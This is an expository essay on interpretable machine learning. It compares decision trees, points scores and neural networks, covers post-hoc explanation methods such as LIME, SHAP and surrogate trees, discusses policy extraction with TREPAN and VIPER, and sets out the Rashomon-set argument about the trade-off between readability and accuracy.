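Muehlhauser's question about scale is the hardest. Nobody can read 100,000 rules, or a Bayesian network with 100,000 nodes. A user can query the network for the probability of a particular fact, which may not be possible with the rules. This suggests a weaker standard than reading, since a person may partly understand a model that is too big to read if they can get reliable answers to questions about it.

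### A short rule that needs an enormous tree

Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets at least 11 of 21 conditions, such as having a steady job or no missed payments. The rule can be written in one line as a points score, where each condition that holds adds one point and the bank approves anyone with 11 or more points.

The same rule can be written as a tree with one condition per question. After ten yeses the outcome is still open, because the remaining 11 answers could all be no. A path can end in approval only after 11 yeses and in refusal only after 11 nos. Every path therefore has at least 11 questions, so the tree has at least 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves.

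The real number is much higher, since most applicants have a mixture of yeses and noes and need longer paths. Counting every sequence of answers that ends with the eleventh yes or the eleventh no gives

2 × (21 choose 10) = 2 × 352,716 = 705,432 leaves,

whatever order the questions come in. An optimal search can't improve on this, because no smaller tree states the rule exactly.

A small tree can only approximate the rule poorly. If each condition holds for half of all applicants, independently of the others, a tree with three questions on each path matches the rule for just 63% of applicants. Someone who had tried only trees might conclude that the task needs a black box.

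Points scores have limits too. In the earlier fraud example, an order was fraudulent when exactly one of its two addresses was abroad. A tree can represent this rule with four leaves, but no points score can. If a foreign billing address and a foreign delivery address each earn enough points to flag an order, then an order with both earns even more points and is also flagged, although it is legitimate.

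Readability depends on whether the form of the model suits the rule it expresses. A policy that required trees would exclude some models that are easier to read than any tree. The white-box proposal is more plausible if the small tree is one of several examples of a readable model.

### Questions a computer can answer exactly

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) formalizes some questions that people might ask about a model's decision and compares how hard they are for a computer to answer for different kinds of model. All features are yes/no. In the table, "fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other entries name classes of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

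| Question | Decision tree | Points score | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few facts would have to change to reverse the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts settle the decision, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Of all possible cases that share these facts, how many get a yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

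The applicant who earned $42,000, had missed a payment and had one month's savings shows why trees do well on the first question. A program works upwards from the leaves and, at each question in the tree, records the smallest number of answers that would have to change to reach a leaf with the other prediction. At the savings question that number is one, so a single change would be enough.

Counting the combinations of answers that lead to a given prediction is just as easy. A leaf reached after one yes/no question covers half of all possible combinations, and a leaf reached after three covers an eighth. The borrower tree predicts default at one leaf of each kind, so it predicts default for 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 of the combinations.

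Every question in the table is harder to answer for neural networks than for trees. Neither trees nor points scores are easier overall. Counting is hard for points scores only when the points can be large, irregular numbers. It is manageable with small whole numbers, like those a person would add up by hand, and even in the hard cases a computer can quickly get a close estimate. Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that it is harder to answer questions about deeper networks than about shallow ones.

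The difficulty of explaining a tree ensemble can depend on its number of trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines five questions, including all four in the table. If the number of trees is fixed, four of the five can be answered in polynomial time, but the exponent can grow with the number of trees. This guarantee may be useful for a forest of three trees, but it is of little use for 500 trees with eight leaves each, because there are 8⁵⁰⁰ ways to pick one leaf from each tree. The remaining question, finding the smallest set of facts, is already hard for a single tree. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to lists and sets of rules.

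These results partly support the common belief that trees are more open than neural networks. A bank that uses a tree can tell every refused applicant the smallest number of facts that would have to change. But the results concern how quickly a computer can answer such questions, not whether a person can read the model. A program could quickly answer most of them about the tree with 705,432 leaves, which no official will read. Speed is also judged relative to the size of the model, so a badly suited type of model can do well on this measure even when it is far too large. Hardness refers to the worst case, so a particular network may be easier to question than the table suggests. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability involve human judgement, and they do not claim that theirs is the right one.

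### When a path says more than the reason

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that paths in decision trees tend to include conditions that make no difference to the decision. So the claim that the path is the reason for the decision, which is part of the usual case for trees, is often not quite true.

One of their examples is a textbook tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a message:

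- Is the message long?
  - Yes: skips.
  - No: does it start a new thread?
    - Yes: reads.
    - No: does the reader know the author?
      - Yes: reads.
      - No: skips.

The path for a short follow-up message from a known author has three conditions, but two are enough. The tree predicts "reads" for any short message from a known author, whether or not it is a follow-up. The follow-up condition is on the path only because the question about threads comes before the one about authors.

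The borrower tree has the same flaw. The applicant's rule began with "If income is at least $30,000", but that condition is unnecessary because the tree also predicts default for everyone with a lower income. Anyone with a missed payment and less than two months' savings gets the same prediction, whatever their income. Reading the rule, the applicant might reasonably think that her income affected the prediction. Another of the tree's four paths also has an unnecessary condition.

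Izza and colleagues tested two tree-learning programs on 67 public datasets. In the trees from one program, which limited depth to six, an average of 32.1% of paths had at least one unnecessary condition. The average for the other program was 46.9%. In some trees the share was above 85%. In the published examples of optimal trees they checked, between 55% and 75% of paths also had unnecessary conditions. One path for a tic-tac-toe position listed five conditions where two were enough.

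Better search can't always remove unnecessary conditions from a tree's paths. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. Any tree that states this policy correctly must have a path that checks all ten signs and finds only the last one, although that sign alone is enough for refusal. Izza and colleagues prove the equivalent result for any number of warning signs.

Removing the unnecessary conditions is easy, however. A program drops one condition at a time and checks whether the remaining ones still guarantee the same answer. If they do, the condition stays out. For the trees with limited depth, this took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree. No more conditions can be removed from the resulting reason, but a shorter reason may exist. Finding the shortest one is the only question in the table that is hard for trees.

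Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means having short explanations, trees should not count as interpretable. That is too strong if the purpose is control, because a path with an unnecessary condition is still true, and anyone can check it against the tree. But the finding does undermine the habit of reading a path as a list of the things that mattered. A bank that gives people reasons should first remove the unnecessary conditions from the path, and publish the tree so that people can check what was removed.

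### How well people read trees

None of these definitions shows what people can do with a tree. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) argues that researchers need controlled experiments to find out which kinds of simplicity help people. There is no standard test. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), for example, measures simulatability by the share of multiple-choice questions about a formula's output that people answer correctly.

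*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees, rules and decision tables, which list combinations of conditions with the outcome for each. Business students who had never used any of these formats classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent, while the researchers recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence. Students performed better with decision tables than with trees or rules. In another study from the same year, 50 students compared pairs of models and found trees easier to understand than rules. Neither result supports treating the tree as the best format for every reader.

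The most detailed evidence on trees comes from *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016). They asked 69 people in Slovenia and Croatia questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sort animals into classes such as mammals and birds. The respondents were data-mining experts, computing students and other IT specialists, and 52 of them completed all the tasks.

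| Task | People | Correct | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 69 | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Say which features would have to change to put it in another class | 52 | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Check a statement against the tree | 52 | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Find the unusual property of some members of a class | 52 | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

People were very good at following a path but much worse at finding the unusual property, which meant looking over most of the tree. Experience also mattered more on that task, where experts got 89% right and students 64%. When asked what would have to change, experts got 96% right and students 83%. An auditor's search for a hidden pattern is more like finding the unusual property than classifying an animal. Success at following single cases is therefore weak evidence that officials can spot a problem in a whole tree,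 especially since these respondents all had some background in computing.

The survey also gives some support to counting leaves. Across 11 trees, the number of leaves correlated at 0.97 with how difficult people rated the tree, compared with 0.57 for depth. For individual questions, time and difficulty depended most on how far down the tree a person had to read. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most important information and the most common cases near the top.

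Presentation made a large difference. When respondents compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, they preferred a diagram to plain text by an average of 2.31 points, 4 leaves to 10 by 1.92, and meaningful names for features and classes to meaningless ones by 1.54. A bank could make its tree easier to read by using a diagram and meaningful names, without changing the tree's decisions.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* says that people can comprehend models of only about seven rules or nodes. That limit seems too low for using a tree, since people classified animals almost perfectly with trees of up to 11 leaves. It may be more accurate for a tree that someone has to remember. In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues studied people learning to classify cases themselves from a tree's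 rules. They had to choose a subset of the rules because too many would overload the learner.

Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to much larger trees, and want tests in fields such as medicine and bank lending, where numbers matter more. They deliberately chose animals, a subject everyone knew. Respondents who lost their place in a tree could still rely on knowing that birds have feathers, but a new loan officer has no such knowledge of who defaults.

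## Explaining a black box versus replacing it with a tree

A bank that worries about losing accuracy may prefer to keep its neural network and work out reasons for each decision afterwards. Its letter to a refused applicant could give the same reasons as a letter from a bank that uses a tree, such as a missed payment and low savings. But the tree's path is the calculation that led to the refusal, while a separate method produces the network's reasons after the decision. Researchers call this a post-hoc explanation. If people could learn as much from it as from a readable model, they could control black boxes too, and the second premise of the white-box argument would no longer hold.

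### How LIME, SHAP and surrogate trees work

LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular methods, explain one decision at a time. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) creates many slightly altered copies of the applicant, some with more income, some with fewer missed payments, and runs them through the black box. It then fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of the features, giving more importance to the copies closest to the real applicant. The weights in this simple model are the explanation. They describe how the black box behaves only for applicants similar to this one, and the next applicant may get quite different weights.

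SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Here the payout is the gap between the applicant's score and the average score, and the features share it. Let v(S) be the black box's average output when the features in a set S keep the applicant's values and the others vary. With n features in all, feature j gets

Φⱼ = the sum, over all sets S without j, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

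SHAP credits each feature with the average amount it adds to the estimate, over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a black box uses only two features, and its average estimate of default risk is 40%. For one applicant, including only her missed payment raises the estimate to 55%, including only her low savings raises it to 50%, and including both raises it to 80%. The missed payment adds 15 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so SHAP credits it with 22.5. Savings get the average of 10 and 25, which is 17.5. Together they account for the 40 points between the average estimate and hers.

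A surrogate tree approximates the whole black box. The programmer takes a set of cases, replaces the real outcomes with the black box's outputs, and trains an ordinary decision tree on the relabeled cases. The tree learns to predict the black box's outputs, whether or not they are correct. Its fidelity is the share of cases on which the tree and the black box give the same output.

### The case against explaining

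Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that always agreed with the black box would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that sometimes disagrees misdescribes the black box in those cases, and a reader who can't tell which cases they are has no good reason to trust it in the others.

Suppose the bank's network decides 1,000 applications, and a surrogate tree has 90% fidelity. The tree reaches the opposite decision for 100 applicants, including some whom the network refuses and the tree approves. The bank can find these people by running both models, which partly answers the objection, but it still has no reasons to give them. The 90% figure may also be less meaningful than it sounds. If the network refuses only 100 of the 1,000, a tree with a single leaf that approves everyone also has 90% fidelity, but it can't explain any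 of the refusals.

The 900 cases of agreement are a bigger problem, because two models can give the same output for different reasons. Rudin's example is an analysis of COMPAS, a secret score used by US courts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race as one of the variables, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But age and criminal history are both correlated with race, and COMPAS does not appear to be linear. Race could therefore have improved ProPublica's fit without being part of the COMPAS formula. Comparing outputs can't catch this kind of mistake. Similarly, the reasoning that a language model writes out alongside its answers may not be how it reached them.

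This argument works best against surrogates, which stand in for the whole model. A narrower explanation can be true without making the black box redundant. If the bank tells an applicant that the network would have approved her with two months' savings, it can check this by running the network once more. So "must be wrong" is too strong, though a true explanation of one decision may reveal very little about the model.

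*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise test of whether an explanation is informative. It starts with all the models that would give the applicant the same result, then keeps only those that also fit her explanation. The explanation is informative only if the remaining models are, as a group, less able to fit arbitrary data than the original set. A SHAP explanation fails this test if she knows only that the model is a decision tree, but passes if she also knows that the tree is shallow. Learning which change would have reversed the decision is informative if she knows that the model's output can't jump sharply between similar cases, but not if she knows only that the output has no breaks or corners.

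Günther and colleagues conjecture that any model with useful explanations of this kind for every case must already be simple. The developer could help by guaranteeing that the model is simple, or that an explanation holds for all similar applicants. Without such guarantees, they find it hard to imagine that these methods could satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which concerns the right to an explanation. A path through a tree provides this kind of guarantee because everyone who meets its conditions gets the same result.

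### Replies to Rudin

Defenders of post-hoc explanations mostly accept that these explanations are imperfect copies of the model's reasoning. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments either, and that scientists learn from idealised models they know to be false. In one experiment they cite, radiologists using an AI system to find lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when it highlighted the areas that most affected its output. They also cite studies in which explanations increased people's overreliance on a system, or made the person and system together perform worse than with no explanation. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise treats explanations of single decisions as limited tools that need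 testing.

The radiologist can manage with an unfaithful explanation because she can look at the X-ray herself, but the refused applicant has nothing to check the explanation of the network's decision against.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, put numbers on how much explanations leave out. They reasoned that a good explanation should contain enough information for someone to work out the black box's predictions without running it. They tried this on 13 real datasets with four kinds of black box, including random forests and neural networks:

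1. Train the black box, and use SHAP or LIME to explain its outputs on many training cases.
2. For each feature, plot the credit it received against its value, and average the points into a curve. The curve for savings might add 10 points of risk at one month and subtract 15 at six months.
3. For a new case, read off each curve at that case's value, and add up the results and a constant.
4. Compare the totals with the black box's outputs and with what actually happened.

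They fitted only the constant, so the rebuilt model could not learn anything that the explanations lacked. As a check, they shuffled the values within each curve, which made the rebuilt predictions worse than always guessing the average.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Readable model, fitted directly to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP explanations | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from LIME explanations | 0.845 |

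The readable model here adds up one curve per feature, 57 of them on one dataset, rather than using a tree. Given random pairs of cases with opposite outcomes, it ranks 900 in 1,000 correctly, compared with 917 for the black box and 895 for the model rebuilt from SHAP. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that their results "lean the other way" from Rudin's advice, since a user can keep the more accurate model and lose little of what the readable one would have shown. They don't claim to settle the matter, because their score can't measure whether people can audit or contest a decision.

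The small gap between 0.900 and 0.895 is good evidence that SHAP explanations are informative, at least for an analyst who has many of them. A refused applicant has only one, which is the situation Günther and colleagues consider. But the study also partly supports Rudin. The sum of SHAP's curves accounts for about 80% of the variation in the black box's output. Much of the rest consists of interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In the borrower tree, for example, a missed payment matters only for people who earn at least $30,000. No sum of separate curves can express this. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's remaining lead to such interactions, so the extra accuracy that justifies keeping the black box comes from the part that these explanations leave out.

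Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that astronomers can trust an opaque method for reconstructing images of black holes without explaining it, provided that other methods independently check its results. A bank would find it harder to check a lending model this way, because it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### TREPAN: questioning a network to grow a tree

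Rudin's remark that a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary also suggests a use for black boxes. A programmer can train a network, extract a tree from it, deploy the tree and discard the network.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced an early method called TREPAN in the mid-1990s. They wanted trees that describe networks, but the same trees can make decisions themselves. TREPAN works like this:

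1. Run the training cases through the network, and replace their real outcomes with the network's answers.
2. Before choosing a question, make up extra cases that fit the path so far and get the network's answers for them, until there are at least 1,000 cases to go on.
3. Pick the question that best separates the network's answers. It may take the form "Are at least m of these n conditions true?"
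4. Go next to the leaf with the most disagreement to remove. TREPAN estimates this by multiplying the share of all cases that reach the leaf by the share of those on which tree and network differ.
5. Turn a group into a final leaf once the network almost certainly gives all its cases the same answer. Stop altogether at a size limit, which was 15 questions in the experiments.

The made-up cases make up for the shortage of data near the leaves of an ordinary tree. The borrower tree's last question, for example, rested on 20 people. The "at least m of n" questions help with rules that would otherwise need very large trees. The earlier rule that approves anyone who meets 11 of 21 conditions needs 705,432 leaves in an ordinary tree, but only one question of this kind.

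| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On the promoter task, the tree classifies one sequence in seven differently from the network, which makes it a poor explanation of the network. It looks much better as a replacement, because it classifies 87.6% of sequences correctly, three percentage points less than the network.

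TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those C4.5 learned directly from the data, although the difference on promoters could be due to chance. They also had fewer questions, though more complicated ones. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees had an average of 10 questions and C4.5's had 155. A network may not be needed to find a good tree, however, because C4.5 is a greedy method and a search for the optimal tree might have done as well.

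### VIPER: copying a controller and checking the copy

A program that steers a robot or plays a game makes a long series of choices, each of which changes the situation it faces next, whereas a bank's decision on one loan has little effect on the next application. Researchers call such a program a policy and usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries different actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow.

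Policies are harder to copy. A tree may match a network in nearly every situation the network reaches, but one mistake can lead to a situation the network never reached. The tree has no examples for that situation, so its mistakes can pile up.

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed for this problem, has six steps:

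1. Train a neural network to do the task.
2. Let the network play, and record each situation and the action it chose.
3. Give each situation a weight according to how much the choice matters there.
4. Draw a sample of situations in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to it with CART.
5. Let the tree play. Record what the network would have done in the situations the tree gets into, add these to the data, and return to step 3.
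6. After a set number of rounds, keep the best tree and check it with a verification program.

The weight in step 3 is

weight(s) = V(s) − the minimum, over all actions a, of Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the future reward expected after taking action a in situation s and then following the network, and V(s) is the future reward expected if the network also chooses the action in s. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst action. In cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole, a mistake loses little reward while the pole is upright but may end the run when the pole is about to fall. If the worst action loses 0.5 points in one recorded situation and 50 in another, VIPER is 100 times as likely to draw the second.

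| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Nodes include both questions and leaves, so the cart-pole tree contains just one question. The scores on the first three tasks are the highest possible. The weighting made the Atari Pong tree much smaller, since copying without it took 7,967 nodes to achieve perfect play. The Pong tree's task was also easier than the network's in one respect, because the tree received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle, while the network received the raw image.

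Toy Pong is the best example of what replacement offers. The 31-node tree had a perfect record in testing. Bastani and colleagues then translated the tree and the rules of the game into a formula, and had a solver search for any starting position from which the tree could lose. It found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers traced the failure to a group of situations in which the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a question at the top of the tree to handle them. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

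The original network did not have this fault, so the copying had introduced it. But Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other faults in the network, because networks are much harder to verify. In a related test on Atari Pong, they measured how far a situation could change before the policy chose a different action. This took under three seconds per situation for the tree. For a network, it took between 12 and 649 seconds in four situations, and the program had produced no result for a fifth situation after an hour.

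People had not found the toy Pong fault by reading the tree, even though it had only 15 questions. A computer found it, and people could then understand and repair it because the tree was small. They may not be able to do this with a larger tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER's trees can have too many nodes for a person to work through, even though a computer can always list the rules behind an action.

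### Tree policies since 2024

Newer methods try to find smaller trees or to do without the network. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) introduces DTPO, which trains a tree directly on the rewards. DTPO is competitive with methods that train a tree to imitate a network, so having a network to copy is not always an advantage.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) extracted trees with up to 1,024 leaves from networks for ten control tasks. On most tasks the tree did about as well as the network, and on one version of a moon-landing task it did much better. But on half-cheetah the tree scored 5,023 and the network 8,898, and on Walker2d, which simulates a two-legged walker, the tree scored 1,815 and the network 3,917.

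They then pruned the trees by removing rarely used branches and rerunning the task, keeping a change only if the score stayed high enough. The cart-pole tree shrank to six leaves with no loss of performance. Ringer and Tokic measured readability only by counting leaves, and they say studies with human readers are still needed.

Some researchers verify a tree but deploy the network, which brings back the problem of fidelity. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, did this for simulated drones that search a grid for targets. Their trees had about 1,800 questions each and matched the networks' choices 97.9% of the time. A verification program calculated a 0.3% chance of a collision when the trees were in control.

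A run lasts 200 steps, though, so a disagreement rate of 2.1% means about four disagreements per run. The general bound on the network's collision risk is the tree's risk plus the number of steps times the disagreement rate:

0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Farooq and Iqbal call it vacuous and rely instead on simulations, where the networks had collisions in 0.2% of runs. That is reassuring for the conditions they simulated, but it isn't a proof, and 68% of the disagreements occurred in crowded areas, where drones have the most to coordinate. Deploying the trees instead of the networks would close this gap, though the verification also used a simplified model of how neighbouring drones behave.

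### Which objections carry over to replacement

Once a tree replaces the network in making decisions, low fidelity to the network is no longer an objection. The tree's path doesn't need to match the network's reasoning, and disagreements between the two matter only if they make the decisions worse.

A surrogate may rely on different features from the model it imitates, and this still matters when the surrogate replaces that model. A surrogate that uses race to imitate COMPAS may give a false account of COMPAS, but if a court deployed it, race would affect the court's decisions. Someone therefore has to check which features an extracted tree uses, even if the original network was acceptable. An auditor can at least see those features by reading the tree.

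Rudin also complains that an explained black box leaves people with two models to troubleshoot. Replacing the black box with a tree leaves only one model in use, but a tree that learns from a network's answers will tend to copy the network's mistakes. It can also add its own, and the toy Pong tree added one. Testing the tree against real outcomes, as Craven and Shavlik did, can reveal both kinds of mistake.

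Size is as much a problem for a replacement as for an explanation. A larger tree can follow a network more closely but is harder to read. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that when no tree approximates the network well, the extracted tree performs badly. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that VIPER does not scale well to tasks with many features. A tree for cart-pole needs one question, and a tree for a bank's loan decisions may need only a few, but the Walker2d tree earned less than half the network's score even though it could have up to 1,024 leaves.

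## What readability costs in accuracy

The fourth premise of the white-box argument is that readable models lose little accuracy, or an acceptable amount. Judging by the trees for cart-pole and Walker2d, this is true of some tasks and false of others. The argument depends on which kind of task banks, courts and hospitals have, and researchers have disagreed about that for more than twenty years.

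### A trade-off or a myth

Most researchers used to expect readable models to predict less well. Michie and Johnston accepted this loss of accuracy in 1984, and Muehlhauser, summarizing the common view in 2013, counted many of the most powerful methods among the least transparent. The statistician Leo Breiman, one of the inventors of CART, made the best-known case for a trade-off in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes his claim that "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. His remedy was the random forest, which gives up readability for accuracy.

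Rudin thinks the trade-off between readability and accuracy is a myth for a large class of problems. In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018), an early version of her best-known article, she limits this claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and number of arrests. She writes that neural networks and tree ensembles often do no better on such data than much simpler models, if the data is well prepared.

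Her view comes partly from a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and accounting records for cables laid in the 19th century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The power engineers could understand the simpler models, so they could point out errors in the data and false assumptions. Fixing these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models the team found were small and used carefully constructed features.

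Rudin replies that Breiman compared black boxes with the wrong simple models. In a linear model, each extra year of age has to change the risk by the same amount, which is rarely true of crime or disease. CART is a greedy method, so the B that Breiman gave it for prediction may be too low for trees in general.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had told Breiman much the same in 2001. All his models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well on new cases, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that the company's algorithm was an exception.

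The two sides disagree about whether results like Hoadley's are normal for tabular data. Rudin accepts that neural networks are far better at recognising images, and many of Breiman's examples were tables of medical or financial data, so their dispute is narrower than it seems.

### Why a small model can tie with a large one

Noise is the main reason a small tree can be as accurate as a complex model. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on whether she loses her job next year, which the bank's records can't show. Suppose 30% of the people in some group will default. A small tree predicts repayment for all of them and is wrong 30% of the time. A complex model may estimate the risk at 20% for one half of the group and 40% for the other. Both figures are below 50%, so it also predicts repayment for everyone and is wrong just as often. The separate estimates would still help a bank that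 ranks applicants by risk, so two models can have the same accuracy but different AUCs, which measure ranking.

When many different models predict about equally well, researchers speak of the Rashomon effect, Breiman's name for it, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set as

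R(F, θ) = all models f in F for which L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

F is the class of models allowed, such as trees of depth four or less. L(f) is the share of training cases that f gets wrong, f* is the model in F with the lowest L(f), and θ (theta) is the margin by which a model's error may exceed that of f*. If f* is wrong on 18% of cases and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in F that is wrong on at most 19%. The Rashomon ratio is the number of models in that set divided by the number in F.

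A large Rashomon set makes it more likely that a simple model is among the good ones. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives the original argument, which can be pictured as a map where each model is a point and models that behave alike are close together. Good complex models often form wide clusters, because small changes to them barely reduce their accuracy. Simple models are scattered across the map. If every point in a cluster is near a simple model, and the cluster is wide enough, it must contain at least one simple model, which is therefore also good.

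This only works if simple models can closely approximate the complex ones. Small trees, for example, can't closely approximate the earlier rule about meeting 11 of 21 conditions. The Rashomon set of a complex kind of model is also hard to measure. The 2019 paper suggests looking for a simple model when several very different algorithms reach about the same accuracy, because the set may then be large.

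### How noise favours simple models

Semenova and colleagues wanted to know why so many tables about people have large Rashomon ratios. Their answer has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's errors more variable.
2. More variable errors widen the gap between performance on the training cases and on new ones.
3. The analyst notices this gap in cross-validation and switches to simpler models, such as shallower trees.
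4. Among these simpler models, a larger share is nearly as good as the best, so an even simpler one may do just as well.

Suppose a model is wrong on a share e of cases, and noise then randomly reverses a share ρ (rho) of the outcomes. The model's error rate becomes e + ρ(1 − 2e). If e is 10% and ρ is 20%, the new error rate is 26%. The variance of the errors, which is p(1 − p) for an error rate p, rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Noise also brings the error rates of different models closer together. A second model's error rate would rise from 15% to 29%, so the gap between the two models would shrink from five percentage points to three.

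For the second step, Semenova and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse a near-best model can do on new cases than on the training cases:

gap ≤ (2 / 3n) × log(N / δ) + √[(2σ² / n) × log(N / δ)]

Here n is the number of training cases, N the number of near-best models, σ² the largest variance among them, and δ the chance that the limit fails. With 1,000 cases, a million near-best models and δ at 5%, increasing the variance from 0.09 to 0.19 raises the limit from 6.6 to 9.2 percentage points.

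In a test of the third step, cross-validation chose shallower CART trees as more noise was added to four real datasets. The fourth step was checked on 19 datasets and proved for trees under certain assumptions. As trees get deeper, the number of bad ones grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones.

The argument explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee equal accuracy on any particular dataset. It also depends on the amount of data. With 100,000 training cases in the same example, the limit falls to 0.8 points even at the higher variance, so a lender with many records has much less reason to simplify. Noise still shrinks the differences between models, however many records there are.

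The argument also helps explain why surrogate trees can imitate a network poorly. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that a black box's outputs contain no noise, because the same applicant always gets the same answer. A tree trained on them usually needs many leaves, because it has to copy a complicated function exactly. A tree that copies COMPAS badly might therefore still predict arrests as well as COMPAS does.

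### A trillion good trees

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presented TreeFARMS, a program that lists every good small tree for a dataset. It counts a tree as good if its score, meaning its error rate plus the penalty for its leaves, is at most 1 + ε (epsilon) times the best possible score. If the four-leaf borrower tree is the best, with a score of 0.22, and ε is 0.15, then every tree that scores up to 0.253 qualifies. The two-leaf tree that uses only income scores 0.26, which is slightly too high to qualify.

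The program can't check every tree, because even ten yes/no features and a depth limit of four allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ of them. It uses GOSDT to find the best score, then repeats the search, keeping every tree that meets the threshold. It saves memory by storing trees with the same score together. On the defendant data that researchers use to study COMPAS, with a penalty of 0.005 per leaf, about 10¹² trees scored within 15% of the best.

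This gives people more control over the choice of model. A bank could search the list for a tree that ignores applicants' addresses, or one that never treats a higher income as a reason for refusal. An auditor could also see how much the good trees rely on each feature. If some of them barely use addresses, the bank can't claim that it needs addresses to predict well.

The long list also weakens the idea that a readable path justifies a decision. Two trees can be equally accurate overall and still give the same applicant different decisions. A rejected applicant can check every question on her path without learning that an equally accurate tree would have approved her, or why the bank preferred this one.

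TreeFARMS compares trees only with the best small tree, so it does not settle the dispute about accuracy. A trillion trees can perform almost as well as that tree and still all be much less accurate than a neural network.

### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin's best-known evidence is the three-rule model she compares with COMPAS. A program called CORELS learned the model from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. CORELS searches for the best possible list of rules, much as GOSDT searches for the best tree. The three rules use only age, sex and the number of prior offences, and are equivalent to a small decision tree. Rudin reports that the model and COMPAS have similar false-positive and false-negative rates on the Broward data, although COMPAS can use more than 130 factors.

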